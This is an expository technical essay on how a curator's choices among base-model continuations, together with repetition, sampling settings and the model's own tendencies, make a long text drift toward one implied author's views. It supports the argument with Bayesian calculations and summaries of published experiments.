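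With four candidates, the log-odds of the believer rise on average wherever the session starts. Even when the predictor is almost certain of a sceptic, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of the four will endorse the premise. A long enough session will therefore almost always end with the believer. In this illustration, the AI Safety Camp's early batches of 5 to 10 would be more than enough to cause this drift.

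The starting probability still affects how long the shift takes. From one in a thousand, five endorsing passages bring the believer to roughly even odds, and from one in a million, ten do. When the premise is unusual, each endorsing passage is stronger evidence for the believer, but such passages are also rarer among the first candidates. If a sceptic endorsed the premise in only 1 percent of passages, a single endorsing passage would raise the believer's probability from 10 to 90 percent, but the curator would have to generate about eleven candidates to get one.

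### Choices made for other reasons

A curator doesn't have to care about the premise to cause drift. Let *Q*(*x*|*c*) be the probability that passage *x* ends up in the context after selection, and let *w*(*x*) be *Q*(*x*|*c*)/*P*(*x*|*c*), the factor by which selection makes that passage more or less common. The average change in an author's probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[P(a\mid c,x)\bigr]-P(a\mid c)=\operatorname{Cov}_{P}\bigl(w(x),\,P(a\mid c,x)\bigr)$$

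The right-hand side is a covariance over the passages the predictor would ordinarily write. It measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. If the curator's preferences have nothing to do with which author would write a passage, the covariance is zero and the martingale property still holds. For example, a curator who picks candidates by rolling a die causes no drift on average, however many candidates they generate.

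Most preferences are probably related to authorship. Suppose the curator only wants vivid prose, and half of the endorsing passages are vivid but only a quarter of the others are. If the curator chooses from four candidates and keeps a vivid one whenever possible, the believer's average probability rises from 10 to 13 percent in one step. Deliberate selection raises it to 22 percent, but the smaller increase accumulates in the same way, even though this curator never chose a passage for its opinion.

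Because of the covariance, a curator can also cause drift toward views they don't hold. If funny writers tend to be cynical, a curator who keeps the funniest candidates will also get a more cynical author.

### Selection measured in bits

The size of a curator's influence has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) between the kept text and the model's ordinary output:

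$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x\mid c)\log\frac{Q(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c)}$$

It is zero if selection makes no difference, and it grows as the kept passages become less typical of what the model would have written. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

When the curator always keeps the best of *n* candidates, the divergence has a simple upper bound:

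$$D(Q\,\|\,P)\le\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Each passage has a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's output that the curator likes less. Ordinary passages are spread evenly over these ranks, while the best of *n* has the density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> at rank *u*. With four candidates, a passage at the top rank is therefore four times as common in the kept text as in ordinary output, and one at the middle rank is half as common. The bound is the average of the logarithm of this density over the kept passages.

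The bound is 0.64 nats (0.92 bits) for *n* = 4 and 3.62 nats (5.2 bits) for *n* = 100, the size of Janus's largest batches. A batch of 100 takes 25 times as much generated text as a batch of four but allows less than six times as much selection.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many earlier papers had given it as the exact value. Their proof assumes that the candidates are independent draws from the same context, that the number of possible outputs is finite, and that no two outputs have the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way and adds bounds for other measures of divergence.

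A real curator is less consistent than the formula assumes and might pick differently from the same batch on another day. This inconsistency only weakens the selection, so the bound still holds.

The true value is close to the bound when every possible output is improbable, as with whole paragraphs that the model would almost never write twice. It can be far below the bound when there are few distinct outcomes. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a user who prefers 1. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, or one bit, however many samples the user draws, while the bound grows without limit.

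A curator who cares only about whether a passage endorses the premise is similarly limited. In the 80/20 illustration, the first choice among four candidates amounts to 0.61 bits, and a choice among 100 can't exceed 1.94 bits. Any selection beyond that from a large batch must be for other things, such as style.

Beirami and colleagues also analyse a user who regenerates until a candidate is good enough. If a share *w* of the candidates would pass, the divergence is exactly log(1/*w*). In the run of endorsing passages, the first four choices therefore add 1.94, 1.38, 0.78 and 0.46 bits, or about 4.6 bits in total. The fifth adds only 0.36 bits, yet the text still comes out as the curator wanted. Most of the steering has happened by then, so a curator who remembers accepting nearly everything in the later pages may underestimate how much they shaped those pages.

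*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay about making illustrations with an image generator, gives a rougher count of up to 2 bits for each choice among four images, up to 20 bits for five to ten rounds, and less than 65 bits for a finished picture, including the prompt and the user's saved style preferences. Recording which of four images someone picked takes 2 bits. The smaller figure of 0.92 bits is more useful for drift because it measures how far the choice shifts the kind of output that is kept.

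The essay also includes a guess that a perfect image generator could produce the exact picture a user had in mind from fewer than 30 such choices. A base model uses a curator's choices much more crudely because it receives only the kept text.

Selection adds up over a session. Beirami and colleagues show that when a curator repeatedly picks the best of *n* passages, continuing from each choice, the bound for the whole text is the bound for one choice multiplied by the expected number of choices. Ten rounds with four candidates each require 40 passages and allow up to 9.2 bits. To select that strongly among finished texts, the curator would have to generate about 1,600 texts of ten passages each and keep the best.

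If each of the estimated 600 choices in janus's longest branch was among four candidates, together they could have supplied up to about 550 bits of selection. Most of that selection presumably kept the story coherent and interesting. But in the illustration, fewer than 5 bits raised the believer from 10 to 97 percent, so even a small part of a long session's selection could settle the author's views.

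### Models trained on what people kept

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a related loop in which people choose among a model's outputs and developers train the next model on the choices. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collected the enlarged pictures.

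In their model of this process, a user sees *K* samples and picks sample *x* with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup>, where the reward *r*(*x*) measures how much the user likes it. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. When *K* is very large, one round of this gives

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\bigl[e^{r}\bigr]}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)</sup> in place of the likelihood. The log-odds between two outputs change each round by the difference in their rewards, just as the log-odds of the believer change by ln 4 with each endorsing passage. A smaller *K* slows the process, because no output can become more than *K* times as common in one round.

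Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* scores how much people like an output, rises in each round of training by an amount that depends on how much *e*<sup>*r*</sup> varies between outputs. The average approaches its maximum and the variation disappears, so the model eventually produces only the outputs people like best. When each round also includes real data, the model still moves toward what people like but stays within a limited distance of the original distribution. Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' preferences never change, and their experiments used simple artificial data and small images.

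Retraining in these loops changes the model's weights and so affects everyone who later uses the model, whereas curating a session leaves the weights unchanged and affects only predictions from the context that contains the curator's choices.

The two processes also have different limits. Suppose developers trained a new model to reproduce the kept passages from the forest illustration exactly, and the curator again chose from batches of four. The share of endorsing passages would rise from 26 to 70 percent after one round, 99 percent after two, and almost 100 percent after three. In a session, the share stops at 80 percent, because the context can only make the believer more probable, and this believer doesn't endorse the premise in every passage. The curator could get a more insistent text only if the model could already imitate a more insistent author.

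There is also a difference in what spreads. In Ferbach and colleagues' equation, each output becomes more or less common according to its own reward. In a session, a kept passage also favours whatever else its likely author might write. (A real retrained network would generalise from the kept examples too, but the theorem leaves this out.)

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when two models each train partly on the other's output, more curation of one can leave it less aligned with its own users' preferences. Its curated output changes the second model, whose output is then used to train the first. In a session with a single model, the output doesn't pass through a second model, so this result gives little reason to expect a curator's selection to backfire there.

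The curator can also change during a session. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. In its setup, users pick from *K* candidates, developers retrain the model on the picks, and the users' preferences then move some way toward the new model's average output. The paper cites earlier evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions.

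When the training data consist only of curated output, this system has many possible end points. In each, the model produces a single item and the users have come to prefer its features. Wei and colleagues call the approach to such a state "winner lock-in", and larger batches speed it up. They describe even a slight initial advantage as enough, but their convergence theorem applies only if the item makes up more than three quarters of the model's output at the start and the users' preferences are already close to it. If developers mix in enough outside data at each round, there is only one end point, and the system reaches it from any start. Wei and colleagues confirmed these patterns with image generators and with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on news articles.

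A similar feedback could occur within a session, without any retraining, though this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. A curator with no opinion about forests might at first pick almost at random. The believer's probability would then be a martingale, but a few early passages might happen to raise it. After an hour of reading passages that endorse the premise, the curator might start to prefer them, and selection would then favour the believer. The text would end up committed to a premise that neither the curator nor the model favoured at the start, and the curator, now holding that premise, might remember having chosen it. Another session with the same model and curator could have gone the other way.

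## Does the text drift even when nobody selects?

An ideal predictor that samples from its own probabilities is, on average, no more likely to write like any particular author after a thousand passages than at the start. Real models only approximate such a predictor, and many people run them at settings that alter the probabilities. The text can therefore drift over a long session for reasons unrelated to the curator.

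Measuring the effect of selection requires subtracting those changes. Suppose the share of candidate passages that assume forests have memories rises from 20 to 60 percent over a curated session. If the share rises from 20 to 35 percent when passages are picked at random, the curator's taste accounts for only 25 of the 40 points. Nobody seems to have run this comparison with a base model, but researchers have measured several ways text changes when a model writes unattended.

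### Coin flips that lean toward one side

Falck and colleagues tested whether real models have the martingale property, using data so simple that they could calculate how a Bayesian predictor would behave. In the first of three experiments, they told each model in the prompt that a list of ones and zeros came from independent tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. The model then continued the list after, for example, 50 tosses. The true chance of a one was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and each model wrote 200 continuations per setting.

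One check compares the first half of each continuation with the second half. If *z* is the result of a toss, *n* the number of real tosses, *m* the length of a continuation and *J* the number of continuations, the statistic is

$$T_1=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left(z^{(j)}_{n+i}-z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\right)$$

It should be close to zero, and a negative value means ones became more common as the model went on. Another check is whether a generated toss is as strongly related to a toss several places later as to the next one. For a Bayesian predictor the two relationships are equally strong, because each toss gives information only about the coin. A model that tends to copy its latest output would fail this check.

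When models wrote 25 tosses after seeing 50, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor. The main exceptions were GPT-4 and the smaller of two GPT-3 models, which was too weak for the task. When the models wrote 100 tosses, more of the results fell outside that range. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B also wrote 1,000 tosses after seeing 100, and the share of ones kept rising, even though nobody had selected the tosses and nothing in the data explained the trend.

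The second experiment used random numbers from a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. Every model except GPT-3.5 often passed when the average was 0 but clearly failed when it was −1, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 had a different fault. Its numbers had a variance of 0.71, whereas any Bayesian predictor's would have had a variance above 1. The third experiment used written records of patients with or without a fever and a disease, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed it.

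Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate as they saw more real tosses. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 gained certainty too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closest to Bayesian behaviour.

Long continuations fail partly because errors have more chances to occur. If a model has a probability *p* of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in *m* steps with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. At one percent per step, that is 22 percent after 25 steps and 63 percent after 100. Falck and colleagues expected some failures and removed outlying continuations before computing their statistics, so a few failed lists do not explain the results.

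### How much of the Bayesian account survives

These experiments refute the claim that language models follow Bayes' rule exactly. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a model's predictions shift roughly as if it were estimating who wrote the text, because most of the models stayed close to Bayesian behaviour over short continuations of coin tosses. The data were also artificial, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge.

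Their test would also need changing to work on essays. A coin's chance of landing heads stays the same throughout a series, but essayists often introduce a thesis cautiously and assert it freely later. An ideal predictor would reproduce that pattern. In an unselected session, the share of candidates that endorse the thesis could then rise from two in ten to four in ten, even though the probability of each latent author stayed the same on average. So drift without selection can come from the way documents normally develop as well as from faulty inference.

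Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, keep the Bayesian reading by assuming that the order of the examples makes little or no difference to the model. Falck and colleagues had cast doubt on something close to this assumption. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) responds more directly. It treats present models as inexact Bayesian predictors and measures the departure as the extra code length needed to record the data when the model is sensitive to order. A small increase would reassure someone who wants accurate predictions, but it would reassure a curator less, since a slight error that always points the same way can build up over hundreds of passages.

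Later test results conflict with Falck and colleagues' account of when the drift occurs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities of the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When the context began with five answers from separate runs of the model, most of the early shift disappeared. Kim and colleagues suggest that a few answers contain too little information about the model's uncertainty, while a longer list summarizes it.

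*Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in prior-fitted networks, which are trained on artificial datasets to imitate Bayesian prediction. Their predictions became slightly too narrow in the first few steps and were stable afterwards.

The coin tosses drifted more as the lists grew, while the multiple-choice answers drifted early and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. These results show that drift can happen without selection, but an essay doesn't closely resemble either task, so a curator can't tell from them whether to expect it in the first few passages or in the last few hundred.

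### Repetition that reinforces itself

Text that nobody selects can also get stuck in a loop. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always taking the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Given an opening about a lunar crater, the model soon began repeating the same sentence about the crater's location. In the human-written articles, about 0.02 percent of sentences repeat the one before.

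To find out why, the researchers took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, and made 1,000 more out of random words. They put up to 100 copies of a sentence into the context and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. In the second copy, more than 90 percent of the tokens were already more probable than in the first. The probabilities then rose almost without interruption until they reached a ceiling. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which makes a model especially prone to repeating its own sentences.

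*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in two families of base models, OPT and LLaMA, ranging from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. As copies of "Answer is A" accumulated in the context, LLaMA-7B's probability for the final "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies of a sentence greatly raised its probability in every model, even when the sentence was a string of random tokens.

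The repeated text doesn't have to be a whole sentence. Another test kept two tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced all the others at random in each copy. After several copies, the probability the model gave the second token rose to about 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, regardless of the distance. The effect was stronger in larger models.

In a curated essay, "forest" might come to predict "remembers" because the words have occurred together, without any inference about the author. A model would learn this habit from its training data. Yan, Xu and colleagues found that in a 5.7-billion-token copy of the English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again.

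Newer models still behave this way. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that probabilities rose both in loops a model fell into unprompted and in loops set off by repetitive examples. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put up to 30 copies of a noun in the context of two Qwen2.5 base models. The probability that the noun would come next climbed, then levelled off at around 20 copies. The models have only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest current base models is uncertain.

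Loops may also build up gradually. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found that, in a model that listens and talks at the same time, the word that dominated each loop had already become more frequent before the loop began. The researchers also inserted "purple", a word that had not come up before, and the more times they inserted it, the more often the two models they tested said it. Speech models differ a good deal from base models, but an early rise in a word's frequency would look much like a growing theme to someone writing an essay.

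Self-reinforcement is compatible with Bayes' rule. After *k* ones in *n* tosses, the Bayesian predictor that Falck and colleagues used for comparison gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next toss is a one. This probability starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after a one and falls to 1/3 after a zero. Ten ones in a row bring it to 11/12. The average of 2/3 and 1/3 is still 1/2, so the reinforcement makes individual runs diverge without moving the average. Greedy decoding would move the average, because it would produce only ones after the first one.

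### Does a repeated premise behave like a repeated sentence?

A curator rarely keeps the same sentence twice. The essay on forests repeats a premise in different words, and the experiments on loops provide little evidence about that kind of repetition. Wang's study is the most relevant, because it also measured the probability of the repeated noun one clause later, in a new sentence.

There, by contrast, the noun's probability rose over the first few copies and then fell as more were added. In Qwen2.5-14B it reached 22 percent after 3 copies but 7 percent after 30. All 13 models showed some decline when Wang measured it word by word, as did 42 combinations of model, sentence and language in Spanish, Chinese, German and French. Heavy repetition of a word can make it more likely immediately afterwards and less likely in the next sentence.

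Wang then replaced the 30 copies with words related in meaning to the noun. In three models that predict the next token, the noun's synonyms together reached a probability of 10 to 16 percent. The noun itself stayed at 1 to 3 percent in these models and one other, compared with 4 to 26 percent after 30 exact copies. Related words therefore made the whole subject more likely but raised the probability of any single word much less.

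This suggests that a premise restated in varied language could spread to new wordings without causing a verbal loop. The evidence is thin, though, because a list of related nouns doesn't assert a premise. These experiments did not test pairs like "Roots store a record of dry years" and "the seedlings know what their elders endured", which share a premise but almost no vocabulary.

Copying and inference about the author may also have different upper limits. A repetition loop can raise a sentence's probability almost to 1, whereas the share of endorsing candidates in the earlier illustration stops at 80 percent.

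### Passing a text along a chain

In the telephone game, each player whispers a message to the next, and the message changes along the way. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had copies of a chat model pass a text along for 50 steps. Each copy received the previous output and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The experiment used six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 1,800 chains.

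They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, and looked for attractors, values toward which a property moves from many different starting points. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts its final value from its initial one:

$$\text{final}=I+s\times\text{initial}$$

Differences between the starting texts survive in full if *s* is 1 and disappear if it is 0. The attractor lies at *I*/(1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − *s*. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its values quickly settled near zero. In most cases, the texts continued to change after the first step, so a single output would not have been enough to tell where the chain was heading.

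The instruction to continue the text, which is closest to what a curator asks of a base model, produced the strongest attraction. This may be partly because each copy saw only the previous continuation, so the original text was soon gone. Perez and colleagues also ran base versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. Their attractors for toxicity and positivity were in about the same places as in the chat versions, so a model can have such tendencies without chat training.

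Facts also change along a chain. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small chat models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times, using 150 documents from each of three collections. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined by a court because his load of slabs fell onto a car. After ten rounds, the bus was fined instead of the driver, and the slabs had become a rock. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision and an explosion.

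The loss depended on the task. On news stories, the average slope of Llama-3.1-8B's factual accuracy score was −0.004 with French as the other language and −0.018 with Thai. For Mistral-7B, the slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared readers' reactions to original texts and to versions that had passed through 100 steps. It warns that such changes can go unnoticed or even please people. A curator who likes how a text has drifted on its own might take credit for the change.

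Each step of a chain starts from a fresh context containing only the latest text, an important difference from a session, where passages accumulate. Suppose that in the forest illustration each new writer sees only the previous passage. The new passage has a 38 percent chance of endorsing the premise if the previous one did, and a 22 percent chance if it did not. The first passage's effect shrinks by a factor of about six at every step, so after three or four steps the rate of endorsement is back near its starting value of 26 percent, whether or not the first passage endorsed the premise.

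In a session, the early passages stay in the context and continue to influence the text. Chains are therefore a good way to find out what a model tends to write once the opening is no longer in its context, but a poor guide to how strongly an accumulated context keeps the model to one view.

### Sampling settings that do some of the selecting

A temperature below 1 acts like a curator who prefers whatever the model already favours. In the notation used earlier for selection, the factor by which temperature *T* makes a token *x* more or less common is

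$$w(x)=\frac{P(x\mid c)^{1/T-1}}{\sum_y P(y\mid c)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at *T* = 0.5 multiplies each token's probability by a factor proportional to that probability. The text can then drift because the model treats it as if it had been written at *T* = 1.

By a rough calculation, low temperatures strengthen whichever side is ahead. Suppose the software applied the temperature to the choice between an endorsing passage and any other, rather than to each token. At *T* = 0.5, the chance of an endorsement would fall from 26 to 11 percent, and the believer's average probability after one passage would be 5.8 percent instead of 10. If the believer had started at 90 percent, the average would have risen to 94 percent.

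Lowering *T* to 0.5 would at first work against a curator with an unusual thesis. With four candidates, the first choice would raise the believer's average probability from 10 to 13 percent, compared with 22 percent at *T* = 1. Once the believer became more likely than the sceptic, the lower *T* would begin to help the curator. It would also raise the final share of passages endorsing the thesis from 80 to 94 percent, so the text would endorse it more often than the believer it imitates.

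In practice, software applies the temperature to each token separately, so lowering it can favour stock wording over the more popular idea. For example, if 60 different tokens, each with a probability of 1 percent, would begin an endorsement of the premise, and one token with a probability of 40 percent would begin a standard denial, then 60 percent of continuations endorse the premise at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, only about 4 percent do.

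Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 90 percent. With *k* = 5, the gpt-4-base story about the boy and his loom could not have begun as it did, because its first token was not among the five most likely.

Nucleus sampling can apply a surprising amount of selection. A nucleus of 90 percent has the same effect as redrawing any token that falls in the bottom tenth of the probability mass. This supplies at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, of selection per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens that could reach 15 bits, while choosing the best of four passages supplies at most 0.92 bits. Most of the 15 bits probably go into avoiding odd words and have no bearing on the thesis, but the nucleus setting may still shape the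 text more than the curator's deliberate choices do, even though the curator never thinks about it.

The experiments support only parts of this reasoning. Xu and colleagues argue that greedy decoding, the extreme case of low temperature, causes loops because it produces highly probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most. They suggest that top-*k* and nucleus sampling help because both keep some randomness, so truncation selects less severely than always taking the top token.

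In the telephone games, the effect of temperature depends on the task. Perez and colleagues found that raising the temperature of Llama3-8B-Instruct made attraction stronger in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks, and Mohamed and colleagues list controlling the temperature among the ways to limit distortion. In those tasks the model is supposed to stay close to a source, and randomness makes it stray. Perez and colleagues saw no such effect in open-ended continuation, the task most like a session.

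### What each cause predicts

The causes can be told apart by where they take the text and by what would stop it:

| Cause | Where the text goes | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The curator's choices | Toward that curator's preferences, so two curators end up in different places | Choosing at random |
| Repetition | Toward words and phrases already in the context, whether or not the curator likes them | Rewording the context without changing its premises |
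| The model's own tendencies | Toward similar text from different openings, whoever is curating | Using a model with different tendencies |
| Low temperature or truncation | Toward the commonest wording, and at first away from unusual premises | Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed |

The subtraction at the start of this section is too simple because the causes overlap. If a curator keeps four passages that contain "remember", the model can keep repeating the word after the curator stops looking for it. A session with random choices would have fewer copies of the word to repeat, so comparing the two would count the repetition as an effect of selection. In a sense it is, since the curator kept those passages, but the effect would be on vocabulary and might involve no inference about a believer.

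The model's tendencies can also hide the effect of selection. If a curator favors an unusual thesis and the model keeps returning to the conventional view, the share of candidates endorsing the thesis could stay level for hours even though both influences are strong. If the curator's taste matched the model's tendencies, the text would move quickly and the curator would seem to have steered it, although it might have gone there anyway.

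## How fast does the drift build up, and how could it be measured?

In the forest illustration, four endorsing passages raised the believer's probability from 10 to 97 percent, but only because the numbers were made up so that each passage was strong evidence. Nobody appears to have measured how fast the drift builds up in a real session. The closest measurements come from experiments in which a chat model reads a growing list of one persona's answers and starts to answer the same way.

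### Learning a persona from its answers

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a certain statement was something it would say. Before this question, the context contained between 0 and 128 others like it, each with a yes or no answer that fitted one persona. The researchers recorded the probability of the persona's answer to the new question. That answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model couldn't do well by repeating one word.

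Of the five main personas, one was psychopathic, one was Machiavellian, one was narcissistic, one rejected morality, and one believed that life has no meaning. The researchers mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and repeated the tests with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. As examples accumulated, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off near its maximum. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct began to match the personas after only a few examples.

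They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its output toward or away from a persona. Pushing toward the persona shifted the curve to the left, so the model needed fewer examples. The effect was the same as if the persona had been more probable from the start. A curator could get a similar effect by opening with a prompt written in a believer's voice.

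A formula with four adjustable numbers made predictions that had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data. The researchers held out data by strength of steering, so when the formula predicted the results at one strength, it had already been fitted to all the context lengths, up to 128 examples, at other strengths. The test therefore doesn't show whether the first few pages of a session are enough to forecast the rest.

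Each data point was also an average over 100 randomly chosen lists of examples, and Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits such averages better than the raw results. If each run switched abruptly but at a different point, the average would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues had suggested in earlier work on coin flips that smooth learning curves may hide sudden changes. A curator's single session could therefore change more suddenly than the average curve.

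The experiment used chat models that answered yes or no. A base model writing prose can continue in thousands of plausible ways, most of which neither endorse nor reject the curator's premise. The examples were also separate questions, while the passages in a session form one continuous text. And the researchers picked personas that chat models rarely adopt, partly because later training suppresses some of the personas' traits. The results therefore suggest a plausible shape for the drift in a session, but they can't be used to estimate how fast it builds up.

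### Why later examples may count for less

If *N* is the number of examples that fit the persona, the formula without steering is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona}\mid c)}{P(\text{not persona}\mid c)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, which is negative for an unlikely persona. The number γ sets how much the first example counts, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later examples lose their effect. With α = 0, every example adds the same amount, as with the ideal predictor in the forest illustration. The persona becomes more likely than not when *N* passes

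$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The derivation starts by assuming that each example counts equally against the alternative to the persona, so that the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*. It then brings in an earlier finding, that a model's error in predicting the next example tends to shrink as a power of the number of examples so far. If the error on example *n* is *A*/*n*<sup>α</sup>, the total over *N* examples is approximately

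$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

In Bigelow and colleagues' model, the evidence grows at the same rate as this total. They took the method from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), where *N* is the amount of training data instead of the number of examples in a context.

This derivation doesn't prove that later examples carry less evidence. An ideal predictor also makes smaller errors as it comes to expect the persona's answers, yet each new answer still changes its log-odds by the same amount. The main support for the formula is therefore its fit to the data.

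### Five passages or twenty-four

The formula applies to the believer and the sceptic from the earlier illustration, who endorse the premise in 80 and 20 percent of their passages. The believer starts at 10 percent, so the starting log-odds are *b* = ln(1/9) = −2.20. Setting γ to ln 4 gives the first endorsing passage its full effect of 1.39. To reach 99 percent, the log-odds must rise by 6.79, to ln 99 = 4.60.

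Under ideal updating, this takes 6.79/1.39 ≈ 4.9, or about 5 endorsing passages. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of *N*, so the same shift takes 4.9<sup>2</sup>, or about 24 passages. The first passage adds 1.39 to the log-odds, the second adds 0.57, and the twenty-fourth adds 0.14.

The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. The next table gives the number of endorsing passages needed to reach 99 percent, rounded to the nearest whole number.

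| Starting probability of the believer | α = 0 (ideal) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 11 | 121 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 24 | 576 |
| 1% | 7 | 12 | 44 | 1,931 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 17 | 69 | 4,739 |

Under ideal updating, a believer who starts at one in a thousand needs less than three times as many passages as one who starts at even odds. For a believer who starts at 10 percent, raising α from 0 to 0.75 multiplies the number of passages needed by more than a hundred. So α is the most important number for predicting the speed of drift, and nobody seems to have measured it for prose.

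### Why a slow start can be misleading

The S-shape is clearest when the model initially assigns the premise a very low probability. Suppose the believer starts with a probability of one in a thousand and the model updates ideally. The first three endorsing passages raise the share of candidates that endorse the premise only from 20 to 24 percent. The next three raise it to 68 percent, and it then levels off near its ceiling of 80 percent.

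Each of these passages multiplies the odds of the believer by 4. When the believer is very unlikely, that barely affects the candidates, since nearly all of them are still written in the sceptic's style. Near even odds, one passage can raise the believer's probability from 50 to 80 percent. A curator who tested the candidates after three passages and found almost no change could wrongly conclude that the session wasn't drifting.

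Selection adds to the acceleration because endorsing passages become easier to find. If a curator looks at two candidates per round, the chance that at least one endorses the premise is 36 percent at first and rises to 90 percent once 68 percent of candidates endorse it. The calculations above count only endorsing passages, so they leave out the early rounds when the curator found none.

Neither 5 nor 24 is a forecast for a real session, because the starting probability and the 80/20 split are invented. A real context could also have come from many kinds of writer, and some passages reveal more about their author than others. Even 5 isn't a minimum, because a model that copies words from its context could start repeating the curator's vocabulary sooner than it would by inferring who the author is.

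### What base models have done in similar tests

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the size of single updates in base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the text said that the writer prefers reading social observers and ended with "My favourite author is". They compared the probabilities of Jane Austen and William Shakespeare with and without the remark. They also measured how probable the remark was after each author's name, and used this to calculate how far the log-odds should move under Bayes' rule.

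They did this for 6,460 combinations of evidence and alternatives in ten categories. Every model tended to move in the direction Bayes' rule required, but not far enough. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the log-odds changed by about 46% of the required amount on average, and about a quarter of the changes went the wrong way. Larger models mostly came closer to the rule.

If passages in the forest illustration also had only 0.46 of their ideal effect, reaching 99 percent would take 11 endorsing passages instead of 5. With α = 0.5 as well, it would take about 115. These figures may overstate how slowly base models update. The required changes came from the models' own probabilities, which are noisy, and such noise makes a fitted slope too shallow. Imran and colleagues also found that the shortfall was related to how improbable the evidence sentences were.

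Their study tested one remark at a time, so it gives no information about α. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to a base model as its context grew, though the context was not prose. They arranged 16 nouns in a grid or a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists in which each noun was a neighbour of the one before. The model became better at predicting which nouns could come next as the list got longer.

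When the researchers mixed stretches of the ring into the grid's list, the model needed a longer context before it began to predict the grid's neighbours. In their formula, only text from the grid counts toward learning the grid, so if half of the context comes from the grid, the tipping point comes at twice the length. The model also needed more context for the grid, which has 24 links between words, than for the ring, which has 16. The researchers suggest that more complex structures require more evidence. By analogy, an elaborate framing might take longer to establish than a simple one, but this has not yet been tested in prose.

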